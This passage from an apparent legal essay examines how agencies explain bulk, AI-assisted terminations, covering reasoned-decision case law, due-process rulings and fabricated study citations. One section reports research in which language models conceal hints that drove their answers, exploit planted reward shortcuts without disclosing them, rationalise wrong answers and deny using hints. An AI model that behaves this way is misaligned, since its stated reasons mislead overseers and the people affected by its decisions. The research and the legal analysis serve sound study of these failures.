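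In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Supreme Court showed that a brief explanation can be enough. The Comptroller of the Currency had denied an application for a new bank in a South Carolina town with a short letter, which found no need for another bank and listed the existing ones with their deposits. The justices called the explanation curt, but they could tell from it exactly why he had denied the application.

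By contrast, the D.C. Circuit rejected an agency's stock explanation in *Dickson v. Secretary of Defense* (1995). Former soldiers had asked an Army board to correct their records after the time limit had passed. The statute let the board excuse lateness "in the interest of justice", and the board replied that they had not shown enough to make an exception in the interest of justice. The court held that an agency that merely repeats the statute's words has not explained how it reached its result. In *Amerijet International v. Pistole* (2014), a cargo airline had asked the Transportation Security Administration for exceptions to its screening rules. The same court found the agency's refusals largely conclusory and sent them back, because an agency's statement explaining a denial must be "one of reasoning".

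In *Tourus Records v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2001), the agency refused a company's request to contest a seizure without posting a bond. The D.C. Circuit thought the refusal letter gave only a conclusion, but it upheld the refusal because staff memoranda written at the time supplied the reasoning. An agency that produces files in bulk can therefore keep its letters short if each file holds a real explanation that someone wrote before the decision.

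The letter to the van services, "Your award no longer meets program requirements", would fail under *Dickson*. It would probably pass if it read "Older or disabled passengers made 9 percent of your trips, and the program requires more than half", because that gives a fact about the recipient and the standard the agency compared it with. This version is hardly longer, and it could also go out by mail merge.

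### Form letters and the research grants

In 2025 federal agencies ended thousands of research grants with letters of the first kind. Researchers at the University of California sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin's order of 23 June 2025 in that case, *Thakur v. Trump*, contains the closest judicial analysis of such letters. By then agencies had ended more than $324 million of the university's grants.

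The Environmental Protection Agency, the National Science Foundation and the humanities endowment had each told recipients, in slightly different words, that their awards no longer served agency priorities. Lin held that the letters were probably arbitrary and capricious, for reasons that would apply to most bulk runs:

- The phrase "agency priorities" told recipients that the agency had changed its view of a grant, but not why.
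- Some letters listed several possible grounds joined by "or", so a recipient could not work out which one applied.
- The agencies did not dispute that the letters were their whole explanation, so no fuller reasoning stood behind them.
- Each grant had passed a competitive review. Ending it was a change of position, which requires a reason for the change and some attention to people who had relied on the award.

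The agencies also contradicted themselves. The endowment's letters cited one executive order, but its acting chairman later told the court that this was a mistake and that other orders had guided the review. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency swore that the terminations were independent of any executive order, although the agency had announced that it was carrying out such orders.

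The science foundation's actual criterion was visible in its decisions. The foundation admitted to using "keyword searches and analytics", and on its public list of nearly 1,700 terminated awards, 238 titles contained "equity" or "equitable" and 103 contained "diversity" or "diverse". Anyone who can see the full set of decisions can make this kind of comparison, and it may reveal more about why an agency acted than 1,700 individual explanations would.

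The government appealed. The Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) recounts that a panel refused to suspend Lin's order on 21 August 2025, several hours before the Supreme Court ruled in a parallel case about the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that trial courts probably could not order agencies to reinstate research grants under the APA. In September the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still quoted the panel's discussion of the letters, but the panel withdrew that opinion and replaced it. On 26 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed the part of the injunction that rested on the form letters because that claim probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, so it never decided whether the letters were arbitrary. It upheld the part that rested on viewpoint discrimination.

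In the parallel case, Judge William Young ruled in June 2025 that the directives behind the NIH terminations were "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered the agency to restore the plaintiffs' funding (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). The plaintiffs, led by the American Public Health Association, argued that the agency had never defined the research categories it prohibited and that its reasoning was circular, according to Rikelman's 18 July opinion for the First Circuit (Rikelman, 2025). The court refused to suspend Young's judgment and saw "no obvious error" in the finding of arbitrary decision-making (quoted in Law & Crime).

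The Supreme Court then suspended the reinstatement of the grants but left in place the ruling against the directives. The First Circuit heard argument on the full appeal on 6 January 2026, according to the ACLU's *Federal Appeals Court Hears Case Challenging NIH Grant Terminations* (2026). Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists filings up to 19 March but no decision on the merits.

Two trial judges examined mass terminations and found them unreasoned, one appeals court saw no obvious error in that, and no appellate ruling on the point remains binding. Lin's analysis follows *Chenery* and *Amerijet* closely, and another judge would likely find it persuasive. It remains doubtful which court can hear the claim and what it can order. In August 2026, Guillén (2026) reported a similar split result in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, in which judges ruled against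 the freeze but would not force agencies to pay.

Some judges have gone further and questioned whether a change of priorities is a permissible ground for termination at all. One in Massachusetts held that the government cannot end grants already awarded "based solely on the president's current priorities", according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*. Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award* describes a ruling that the government cannot use a shift in policy to rewrite the terms of existing awards and justify cancelling them. If those rulings stand, better letters would not make that kind of termination lawful.

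### The Health Department's missing studies

*Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, a 2026 case, came closer to the subject of AI. On 23 June the department published notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Three days later it ended nearly all the existing grants, two years early. Two counties and two nonprofit organisations sued. On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the three plaintiffs that held grants.

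The notices required every project to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how the body works in a state of health. They cited studies in support. According to a declaration the plaintiffs filed, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals. Cooper called references that do not exist or do not support the point "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

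Cooper found that the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the notices, based on evidence that the government had not rebutted at that early stage of the case. In ruling on the merits, Cooper did not find that anyone at the department had used AI, and the ruling did not depend on it. Among other defects, Cooper also found that the department had probably ignored evidence, left key terms undefined and changed course without acknowledging the change. The references would have been just as defective if an employee had invented them, because an agency cannot have relied on a study that does not exist.

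The case also illustrates *Chenery*. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all programming had to address abstinence or body literacy, and that grantees could discuss teenage sexual activity where age-appropriate. Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible, but they came from counsel and contradicted what the notices required.

The termination letters were mostly boilerplate. They stated that "some curricula normalize adolescent sexual activity and are not age appropriate" without defining "normalize", and Hennepin County could only speculate about what it had done wrong. King County's letter was more specific, and so easier to test. It faulted the county for not warning about the side effects of birth control, including later infertility. But the plaintiffs had filed evidence that birth control does not cause later infertility, and Cooper found that the department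 had apparently not considered it. The judge blocked the new policy but declined, for the time being, to reinstate the old grants, again because of doubt about which court had the power to do so.

### Whether a generated rationale is a reason

Official reasons normally describe what an official found persuasive. A generated rationale doesn't do this until an official adopts it. It becomes the agency's reason when an officer reads it, checks it against the file and signs a decision that gives it as the ground. A court can then test it against the evidence like any other reason. If nobody reads the rationale, the agency acted on the label alone. The sentence in the spreadsheet then only superficially resembles the staff memoranda in *Tourus*, which came from people who had studied the request.

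An agency might reply that the rationale at least explains the label, a factual claim about the model that researchers have tested. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the label. To test it, researchers usually plant a cue in the question, check whether the cue changes the model's answer, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations gave the actual reasons for their answers. In one version, the researchers reordered the answer choices in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent across 13 tasks, and the models justified their wrong answers on other grounds. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the cue. On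 questions designed to reveal social bias, the models gave stereotyped answers and explained them with details from the scenario in the question.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It used six kinds of hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Among cases in which the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, mentioned the hint in 25 percent and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of candour.

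In a further test, models were trained in settings where a planted shortcut earned full marks for wrong answers. The models took the shortcut more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. Some wrote arguments for why the wrong answer was right.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute what these numbers seem to show. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one, since any short account of a large calculation leaves things out. They found that in some models more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and that allowing longer answers made models mention hints far more often. The distinction is a good one, but it is of limited help to the home-repair agency, because a letter that leaves out the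 deciding factor misleads a household even if every sentence in it is true.

Work from 2026 is mixed. Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* extended the Anthropic test by asking models directly whether they had used the hint. They often denied it, even when the instructions allowed them to use it and the experiment showed that they had. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps to predict what the same model will do when the facts change slightly. The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and about 7,000 altered cases. The explanations improved predictions by between 11 and 37 percent on the researchers' scale, and they helped more than explanations written by a different, stronger model. But between 5 and 15 percent of them were seriously misleading.

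If that range held for the home-repair run, between about 340 and 1,010 of the 6,750 rationales would mislead a reader. This is only an illustration, because the tests used different tasks. The finding suggests that rationales are usually informative enough to use as leads, but they are too unreliable to be the only account of why a household lost its money.

### Label first or reasoning first

A rationale written after the label cannot have influenced that label, because a model writes one word after another. The van-service and humanities prompts both asked for the label first, so the model was in effect completing a text in which the answer was already "No" and an explanation came next.

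Asking for the reasoning first removes that defect, because the label can then depend on the reasoning, though it may not. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers a model gave with and without written reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three of the eight tasks, and more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems. Many bulk labels are closer to the three easy tasks, so a paragraph of reasoning before the label may still have no effect on it.

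The models that Turpin and colleagues tested also wrote their reasoning first, and it still didn't mention the cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without planting a cue, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and produced a coherent argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of inconsistency on 13 percent of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning switched on, on 0.04 percent. The more capable models did much better, although questions with a definite numerical answer are easier for them than a question about whether something is "mainly" the case.

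It is still better to have the model write its reasoning before the label. If an agency asks for the quoted evidence, then the comparison with the codebook, then the label, it at least has text that might have influenced the label. Current reasoning models complicate this because they may work through a problem at length before the visible answer begins, and the vendor may show only a summary of that work. The one-sentence explanation in the spreadsheet is then a separate text, written after both the working and the label.

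The agency can check the rationales without understanding the model. It takes 100 flagged files, deletes the passage that each rationale cites, and runs the files again. If a rationale cites a letter from a second address and the household is still flagged without it, the letter was not necessary to the result. Some flags will remain because a file may hold other evidence, and a few labels change even between identical runs. But if 80 of the 100 flags remain and the files contain little else, officials should stop treating the rationales as explanations. The agency could also change details that ought not to matter, such as the owner's surname or the language of a letter, to test for influences that the rationales are unlikely to mention.

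### Officials rationalise too

An obvious objection is that people are also poor at knowing why they decided something, and courts have long tolerated this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and explained their choice by the stockings' quality. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

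Administrative law does not try to ensure that an agency's stated reasons were its actual reasons. Under *Chenery*, courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave, and the 1941 *Morgan* decision keeps lawyers from questioning officials about how they reached their decisions. Staff often draft an opinion after the agency head has decided. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, point out that agencies already finish much of the work on a rule before the public can comment, and use the final text to protect the rule from lawsuits. They expect that courts will rarely examine how an agency used AI if the rule is sound on its face, unless something outside the rule makes the judge suspicious.

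The law allows an official's public reasons to differ somewhat from their private motives because the official still takes responsibility for the public reasons, and must apply them to the next similar case or explain the difference. That rationale applies when an officer has checked the file. It doesn't help an agency when no officer checked anything, because no one has taken responsibility for an unread sentence in a spreadsheet or committed to applying it in later cases.

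Jones and Ünel were also writing about rules, which an agency explains in one long document that many people have worked on. Bulk letters are more open to suspicion, because hundreds of near-identical sentences, or a log showing that an officer confirmed a file every few seconds, would be the kind of outside evidence they have in mind. The home-repair agency could also have spent an afternoon rerunning its classifier with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a hearing officer. The availability of that test should count against a careless agency.

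### Rewriting one rationale

The airport shuttle in the van programme has wheelchair lifts and a senior discount, but older or disabled passengers make only 9 percent of its trips. The original prompt might have returned "No. The report describes a general shuttle service and does not focus on older or disabled passengers." The label is right, but the reason is close to useless. It cites no figure or page, and it relies on "focus", which is not the word Congress used. The shuttle's manager could fairly answer that the lifts show such a focus. Under *Chenery*, a court could set aside a determination that rested on this reason, even though the result was correct.

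An officer could replace it with four short parts:

- Rule: "The statute limits awards to services that mainly carry older or disabled passengers. The agency's published codebook reads this as more than half of all passenger trips in the last reporting year, and counts passengers aged 60 or over as older."
- Evidence: "Page 14 of your annual report states: 'Riders aged 60 or over, or with a disability, made 4,338 of 48,200 trips.'"
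- Application: "That is 9 percent. The lifts and the discount described on page 3 show that these passengers can use the service, but not that they make most of the trips."
- Adoption: "I read both pages and checked the figures. Because you have drivers under contract until September, the award will end then and not in 30 days. These are my reasons for the decision." The officer's name, title and the date follow.

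A judge can follow every step, and the shuttle service can see what to dispute. It could challenge the count of trips or the reading of "mainly", and under *Loper Bright* a court would decide the meaning of that word for itself. The sentence about the drivers deals with reliance, which Duke's memo left out and which Lin faulted the research agencies for ignoring.

A model could draft the first three parts, and a careful agency would have a program check that the quoted words appear on page 14. The fourth has to come from the officer and be true. If the log shows that the officer opened neither page, that statement becomes evidence against the agency, much as Ross's explanation did.

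Sometimes the officer will agree with the model's label but reject its reason. For example, the model may have flagged a household because of a hospital address, while the officer finds a signed lease showing that the owner has rented the house to someone else. The officer should then record the lease as the reason. This is not an after-the-fact reason, because the agency has not yet made its decision. If the officer first cited the lease after the letter had gone out, it would be too late to support the decision.

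None of these cases forbids a template. The first part should read the same in every letter, since the agency is applying one criterion to everyone. The second and third parts have to come from the recipient's own file, and an officer who can't fill them in has no basis for sending the letter.

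## Notice and a way to contest the result

The rewritten letter to the airport shuttle gives a page number and a count of trips, so the manager can check both. If only the APA applied, the agency could still end the award first and argue about it afterwards. Where due process applies, the agency often has to give the recipient a chance to answer before the decision takes effect.

### Who is owed a hearing

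Two Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver show when people are entitled to a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for paving the street beside their property, according to how much each had benefited. The owners could send written objections, but nobody heard them in person. The Court held that they were entitled to argue their objections, however briefly, and to offer proof if they needed to. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a Colorado board had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent, and the Court rejected a challenge from an owner who had received no hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that it is impractical to hear everyone affected by such a broad rule, and that they are protected by their power over those who make it. He distinguished *Londoner* because it had involved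 a few people, affected "in each case upon individual grounds".

Holmes's distinction in *Bi-Metallic* depended on the kind of question as well as the number of people. The codebook that defines living in the house resembles the 40 percent increase in that case. A label on one household's file resembles the charge to one landowner, because it depends on that household's bills and letters. An agency that flags 6,750 households might claim to be closer to *Bi-Metallic* because the number is large and every file went through the same procedure, but each label still depends on one household's evidence, even when a computer produces thousands of them in an afternoon.

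*Atkins v. Parker* (1985) applied the distinction to benefits. Congress had reduced a deduction for earned income from 20 to 18 percent, which lowered many families' food stamps. Massachusetts sent more than 16,000 recipients a general notice that did not state how much each would lose. The Supreme Court accepted the notice because Congress had made the change for everyone, and people are presumed to know about such changes. In a footnote, the Court distinguished reductions that rest on findings about an individual. The van agency could therefore tell all 3,000 services in one notice that it will count trips instead of people, but whether older or disabled passengers made 9 or 60 percent of a particular service's trips is an individual finding.

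The person must also have a protected interest in property or liberty. A household has a property interest if the statute promises payments to every owner who lives in the house. Applicants are in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether they have a property interest in a benefit they have not yet received, though many lower courts have accepted that they do. Deportation affects a liberty interest, and so can an accusation such as fraud if the government attaches a further legal consequence to it.

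### From *Goldberg* to *Mathews*

Before *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a New York caseworker discussed any doubts about a family's eligibility for welfare with the family, a supervisor reviewed the case, and the family received a letter with reasons and could reply in writing. The Supreme Court required more before payments stopped, because a family that wrongly lost welfare might have nothing to live on while it waited for an appeal. The family had to have a chance to appear in person, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official had to decide on the evidence at the hearing and explain the result.

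*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had ended without a hearing of that kind. The Court upheld the procedure after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the likely value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and work that those safeguards would involve.

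Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court thought recipients less likely to be destitute during an appeal. The decisions also rested largely on doctors' reports, which a person can answer in writing more easily than disputed claims about how a family lives.

In *Mathews*, which agencies often cite as permission to act first, the agency gave Eldridge its tentative conclusion, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply before it stopped his payments. He could then have a full hearing, with back pay if he won. The van services' letter offered none of the steps that Eldridge had before the cut-off.

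### What a month's delay would cost

Suppose the home-repair programme pays each household $200 a month towards a repair loan, and an hour of staff time costs $50. The agency wants to stop all 6,750 flagged payments at once and offer hearings later.

The private interest is substantial but probably weaker than in *Goldberg*, since the programme is not limited to poor households. An owner who has already signed a contract with a builder may still default on it. The risk of error is high. Under *Mathews*, courts assess that risk across the ordinary run of cases, and here the flag is wrong in one case out of three. The notes, letters and bills used as evidence also can't always show whether an owner has moved or is in hospital, but a phone call might.

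The agency could send every flagged household the evidence and wait a month before stopping any payments. In that month, about fourteen people could read all the flagged files, at 20 minutes each. The reading would cost $112,500, and continuing to pay the 4,500 ineligible households would cost $900,000, some of which the agency might recover. If the replies and the reading together caught every mistake, the total cost would be $450 for each eligible household protected, a little over two months' payments. If they caught half, it would be $900. A household that is wrongly cut off and never appeals loses $200 a month for as long as the programme would have paid.

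The Court wrote in *Mathews* that cost alone does not decide the matter. Still, the agency would struggle to call this an unreasonable burden. The balance would change if the classifier's precision were 99 percent, because only about 68 of the 6,750 households would then be eligible, and the same month of delay would cost more than $21,000 for each of them. If the agency could prove that level of precision, a judge might well accept prompt hearings after the cut-off, with back pay. The sample of 300 files therefore bears on due process as well as reasoned decision-making.

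### Automated cut-offs in Idaho, Michigan and Tennessee

Courts have already reviewed bulk decisions by older software, mostly in state programmes. The Fourteenth Amendment imposes the same basic due process duty on states that the Fifth imposes on federal agencies, so these cases are good guides for both.

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, revealed that officials had discarded about two-thirds of their records as faulty and built the formula on the rest. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that restored earlier budgets because the notices had not given specific reasons for the cuts. A year later Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated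 due process, a defect that better notices could not have fixed.

Michigan's welfare agency compared its food-assistance rolls with a police database of outstanding felony warrants and automatically disqualified the people who matched, more than 19,000 of them. Walter Barry, a man with a developmental disability, lost his benefits because someone wanted by the police had stolen his identity. The notices referred to a "criminal justice disqualification" and directed people to the police. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that the state had used the wrong criterion, since federal law disqualifies people who are fleeing from justice and a warrant alone does not prove that someone is fleeing. It also held that the notices violated due process because they lacked individual reasons. Recipients could not tell which warrant was at issue, so an innocent person had little to rebut.

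Between 2013 and 2015, the same state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, then posted a questionnaire to an online account that many former claimants no longer opened. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system entered a finding of fraud, which brought a penalty of four times the benefits and the seizure of tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let a suit against officials go forward because the facts alleged would violate clearly established due-process rights. Separate damages claims took years longer.

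People could appeal a MiDAS finding, but the system treated a failure to reply as an admission, and those who first learned of the finding when their refund was taken had often missed the deadline. An agency that sends 6,750 letters will get many back undelivered. Some will show that the owner has moved, but others will mean that the owner is in hospital or that the agency has an old address. Someone has to check the reason before the agency treats a missing reply as an answer.

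Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, which moved to an automated eligibility system operated by Deloitte in 2019, also failed people who tried to object. In August 2024, after more than four years of litigation, a federal judge found in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the programme had violated the Medicaid Act, due process and disability law. The findings included missing or misleading notices and the denial of opportunities to contest decisions, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2024). According to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*, the director had blamed eligibility errors on inaccurate data, workers and system defects, and staff had once mailed a document to a horse pasture. In *Case Explainer*, Grusin and Edwards (2024), whose organisation represented the enrollees, describe pervasive flaws. The judge began the opinion by saying that people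 should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024).

An earlier, paper-based process in Tennessee was no better. According to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, a 2019 newspaper investigation found that at least 220,000 children had lost coverage or risked losing it in a system that relied heavily on mailed forms. Notices failed to reach people before agencies used software, but software lets an agency send far more notices.

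### Fast decisions in 2025

Two federal episodes in 2025 involved interests other than money. In one, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database, found roughly 6,400 matches and ended thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their status. Some matches involved charges that prosecutors had dropped. Many students learned of the change from their universities. Judges across the country ordered the government to restore records, mostly because the terminations were probably unlawful under the APA, and the government began restoring them in late April. That left the due-process question largely undecided.

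In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the government had given inadequate notice to Venezuelan detainees whom it accused of belonging to a gang and planned to deport under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. Officials had given them about 24 hours' notice without explaining how to contest removal. Even if a classifier can sort thousands of people in an hour, each of them still needs as much time to find a lawyer or a document.

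### Florida's Medicaid letters

The most detailed recent ruling on what a mass-produced notice must contain concerns Florida's Medicaid programme. For 35 years the state had used one mainframe both to determine eligibility and to generate termination notices, according to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026). The state ended coverage for nearly 500,000 people after pandemic protections expired in 2023. On 6 January 2026 Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled for those who had lost coverage because of their income. In the court's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), she wrote that the notices "border on the incomprehensible".

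The letters divided a family's results into several sections and listed various relatives in each, without identifying whose eligibility the section concerned. Some told people who were losing full coverage that they would receive the "same type of assistance", which state witnesses admitted was untrue. None gave the income figure the state had used. State employees testifying at trial could not always interpret the letters.

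The missing details would have exposed mistakes. A state witness acknowledged recurring system errors, including one that ended new mothers' coverage two months after birth when the law gave them twelve. A mother affected by that error would read that her income was too high. The letter did not name her coverage category, so she had no way of learning that the system had moved her into one with a stricter income limit.

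Florida replied that people could call, visit an office or consult the rules online. Howard found that most calls never reached a queue, and that the agents who did answer had little training in Medicaid. When coverage ended for financial reasons, the system also deleted the screen with the calculation, so agents had to reconstruct it. She would not have accepted even a better call centre as a full substitute for adequate notice, because she agreed with earlier decisions that the government can't send an inadequate notice and make the recipient ask for the rest. She quoted a 1974 ruling that under such a system "only the aggressive" learn why they are losing benefits.

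The order required future notices to identify each person losing coverage, the household size and income that the state had counted, the category the person had been in and the reason for any change of category. The mainframe did not save a record of the other categories it had tested, so Howard let the state link to a table of income limits instead. She declined to order the state to restore coverage for everyone, which it had estimated would cost $155 million a month, or about $310 a person. People who had already lost coverage would get a corrected notice within 60 days and could have their benefits restored during an appeal if they asked in time.

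Florida argued on appeal that Howard had applied the wrong test. Its *Initial Brief* (2026) relied on *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), which requires notice to be reasonably calculated to tell people about an action and let them object, and criticised her use of decisions that had applied *Mathews*. The recipients' *Answer Brief* (2026) responded that *Mullane*, as *Goldberg* clarified it, entitles people to enough information to judge whether a decision is accurate. The state reasonably noted that courts have approved form letters. The Eleventh Circuit had once accepted a standard letter denying black-lung benefits to a miner, but that letter listed three conditions and marked those the miner had failed to prove, while Florida's letters left out both the test and the result.

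The appeals court refused to suspend the order in the spring, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026), and affirmed it on 4 November. Venkatasubban (2026), in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, reports that the judges had repeatedly pressed the state's lawyers about the letters at the August hearing. The state had warned about cost and at trial had called part of the work an "extra-large" project, but it fixed the notices within months of being ordered to, according to Venkatasubban (2026), in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices*. Howard's decision to drop the figures that the mainframe did not store may have made that easier. A court applying *Mathews* to a newer system should be sceptical when an agency claims that it can generate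 6,750 labels but can't put the relevant facts into as many letters.

### What the household must receive and be able to inspect

These rulings give the home-repair agency a fairly clear list for its letter:

- the decision, the person it applies to and the date on which payments will stop;
- the rule in plain words, including any definition that settled the case, such as how many months away count as living elsewhere;
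- the facts the agency found about this household, with the document and date for each, so that the owner can compare them with what they know;
- a deadline that allows time to collect documents, and a simple way to reply by post, phone or online;
- whether payments continue during an appeal, and whether the household would have to repay them if it lost.

The third item separates Florida's old notices from lawful ones. "Our records indicate that you live elsewhere" is not specific enough, but a notice would pass if it read "Your electricity bills from March to August 2026 show almost no use, and a letter of 4 May gives an address in Tampa." An owner who had spent that spring with a daughter in Tampa after an operation would then know what to send.

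The letter can't include everything, so the household should also be able to see the material behind it. The Supreme Court described disclosure of the government's evidence as a long-standing principle in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), which involved an engineer who lost his security clearance because of secret reports about him.

| Material | Mistake it can reveal | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The text that the agency sent to the model | A missing page or misread handwriting | Agency |
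| The codebook and the prompt | A definition that differs from the statute | Agency |
| The label, the generated rationale and the reviewer's notes | A reason in the letter that nobody relied on | Agency |
| Test results for similar files | A tool that often fails on handwritten notes | Agency |
| The model's name and version | A run on a version that nobody tested | Agency |
| The model's internal parameters | Almost nothing that a household could use | Vendor |

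No American court has held that due process requires all of this for every letter. If an officer has read the file and relies on a signed lease, the household mainly needs the lease, because the label only prompted the review. The rest of the table matters when the decision rests at least partly on the label itself. An agency has a fair reason to keep some screening cues private before a run, since publishing its prompt could teach dishonest owners what to hide. That risk doesn't justify withholding a cue from a household that is about to lose money because of it, and it never justifies keeping the eligibility rule secret.

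### Secret scores in Houston and a phone contract in Austria

Houston's school district rated teachers with a program called EVAAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and sought to remove those who scored badly. SAS, the company that produced the scores, kept its formulas and code secret from both the teachers and the district. The district conceded that it could not simply correct one wrong score, because changing it could alter others. In 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith rejected some of the teachers' claims but let their procedural due-process claim proceed towards trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right.

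Smith wrote that when a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact, and he did not order SAS to reveal anything. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. Under this reasoning, the government can buy a secret tool, but it can't use the tool's unverifiable output as the ground for taking someone's property.

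Houston teachers' scores were hard to contest because no document would show the "true" score. By contrast, bills, neighbours and the owner can help establish where a homeowner lives. An agency that decides on those facts can therefore use a commercial model without exposing the vendor's secrets. If it decides on the model's label alone, the owner faces the same difficulty as the teachers. Even full access to the model would help little, because nobody can read the reason for one label from billions of parameters.

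The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a related conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the credit company claimed its logic was a trade secret. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not satisfy that duty, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

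On trade secrets, the court required the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a judge, who would balance the two sides' interests and decide what the customer could see. National law may not set a general rule against access. Americans have no general right of this kind against automated decisions, and a judge usually sees confidential material only if someone can afford to sue. The European procedure would suit a person who lost $200 a month far better than a lawsuit would. Smith's remedy is stronger in one respect, because an explanation alone leaves a bad tool in use.

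The deletion test for checking rationales could also provide the kind of explanation the European court described. The agency would rerun the owner's file a few times without the Tampa letter and tell the owner whether the flag disappeared. The owner would learn which document to dispute, but would still need an official to decide whether the explanation about the operation was true.

### What appeals can correct

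Appeals are useful because owners know things that aren't in any file, and because the agency has to spend time only on people who object. But if one in ten of the 2,250 wrongly flagged households appeals and wins, the agency corrects 225 mistakes and 2,025 remain. Even if half of them appealed and won, 1,125 would remain.

The agency's own statistics would not show that the true error rate is 33 percent. If another 225 households appeal and lose because they are ineligible, the hearing office would report 450 appeals and a reversal rate of 50 percent, which looks alarming. The agency's lawyers would divide the 225 reversals by all 6,750 decisions and report an excellent-looking 3.3 percent.

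This dispute also arose in *Mathews*. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that hearings reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions appealed to them. The Court preferred to count reversals against all denials of benefits, which gave 12.2 percent, or 3.3 percent excluding those that officials had corrected at an earlier stage. It also warned that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well. These lower rates would reflect the error rate only if nearly everyone with a good case had appealed.

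Recent figures suggest that most people do not appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those. About 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. The reversal rate cannot be applied to these, because people appeal their strongest cases and doctors often add missing documents. A random sample is better evidence because it does not depend on who appealed. When the health department's inspector general had reviewers examine a random sample of denials from 2019, they found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

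People have understandable reasons not to appeal. Florida had warned recipients that they would have to repay benefits if they appealed and lost, and Howard thought this discouraged people from challenging a decision they did not understand. A lawyer would cost more than a household in the repair programme could recover in a year. The home-care providers in the Medicare sampling case appealed with some success, but they were businesses with far more money at stake.

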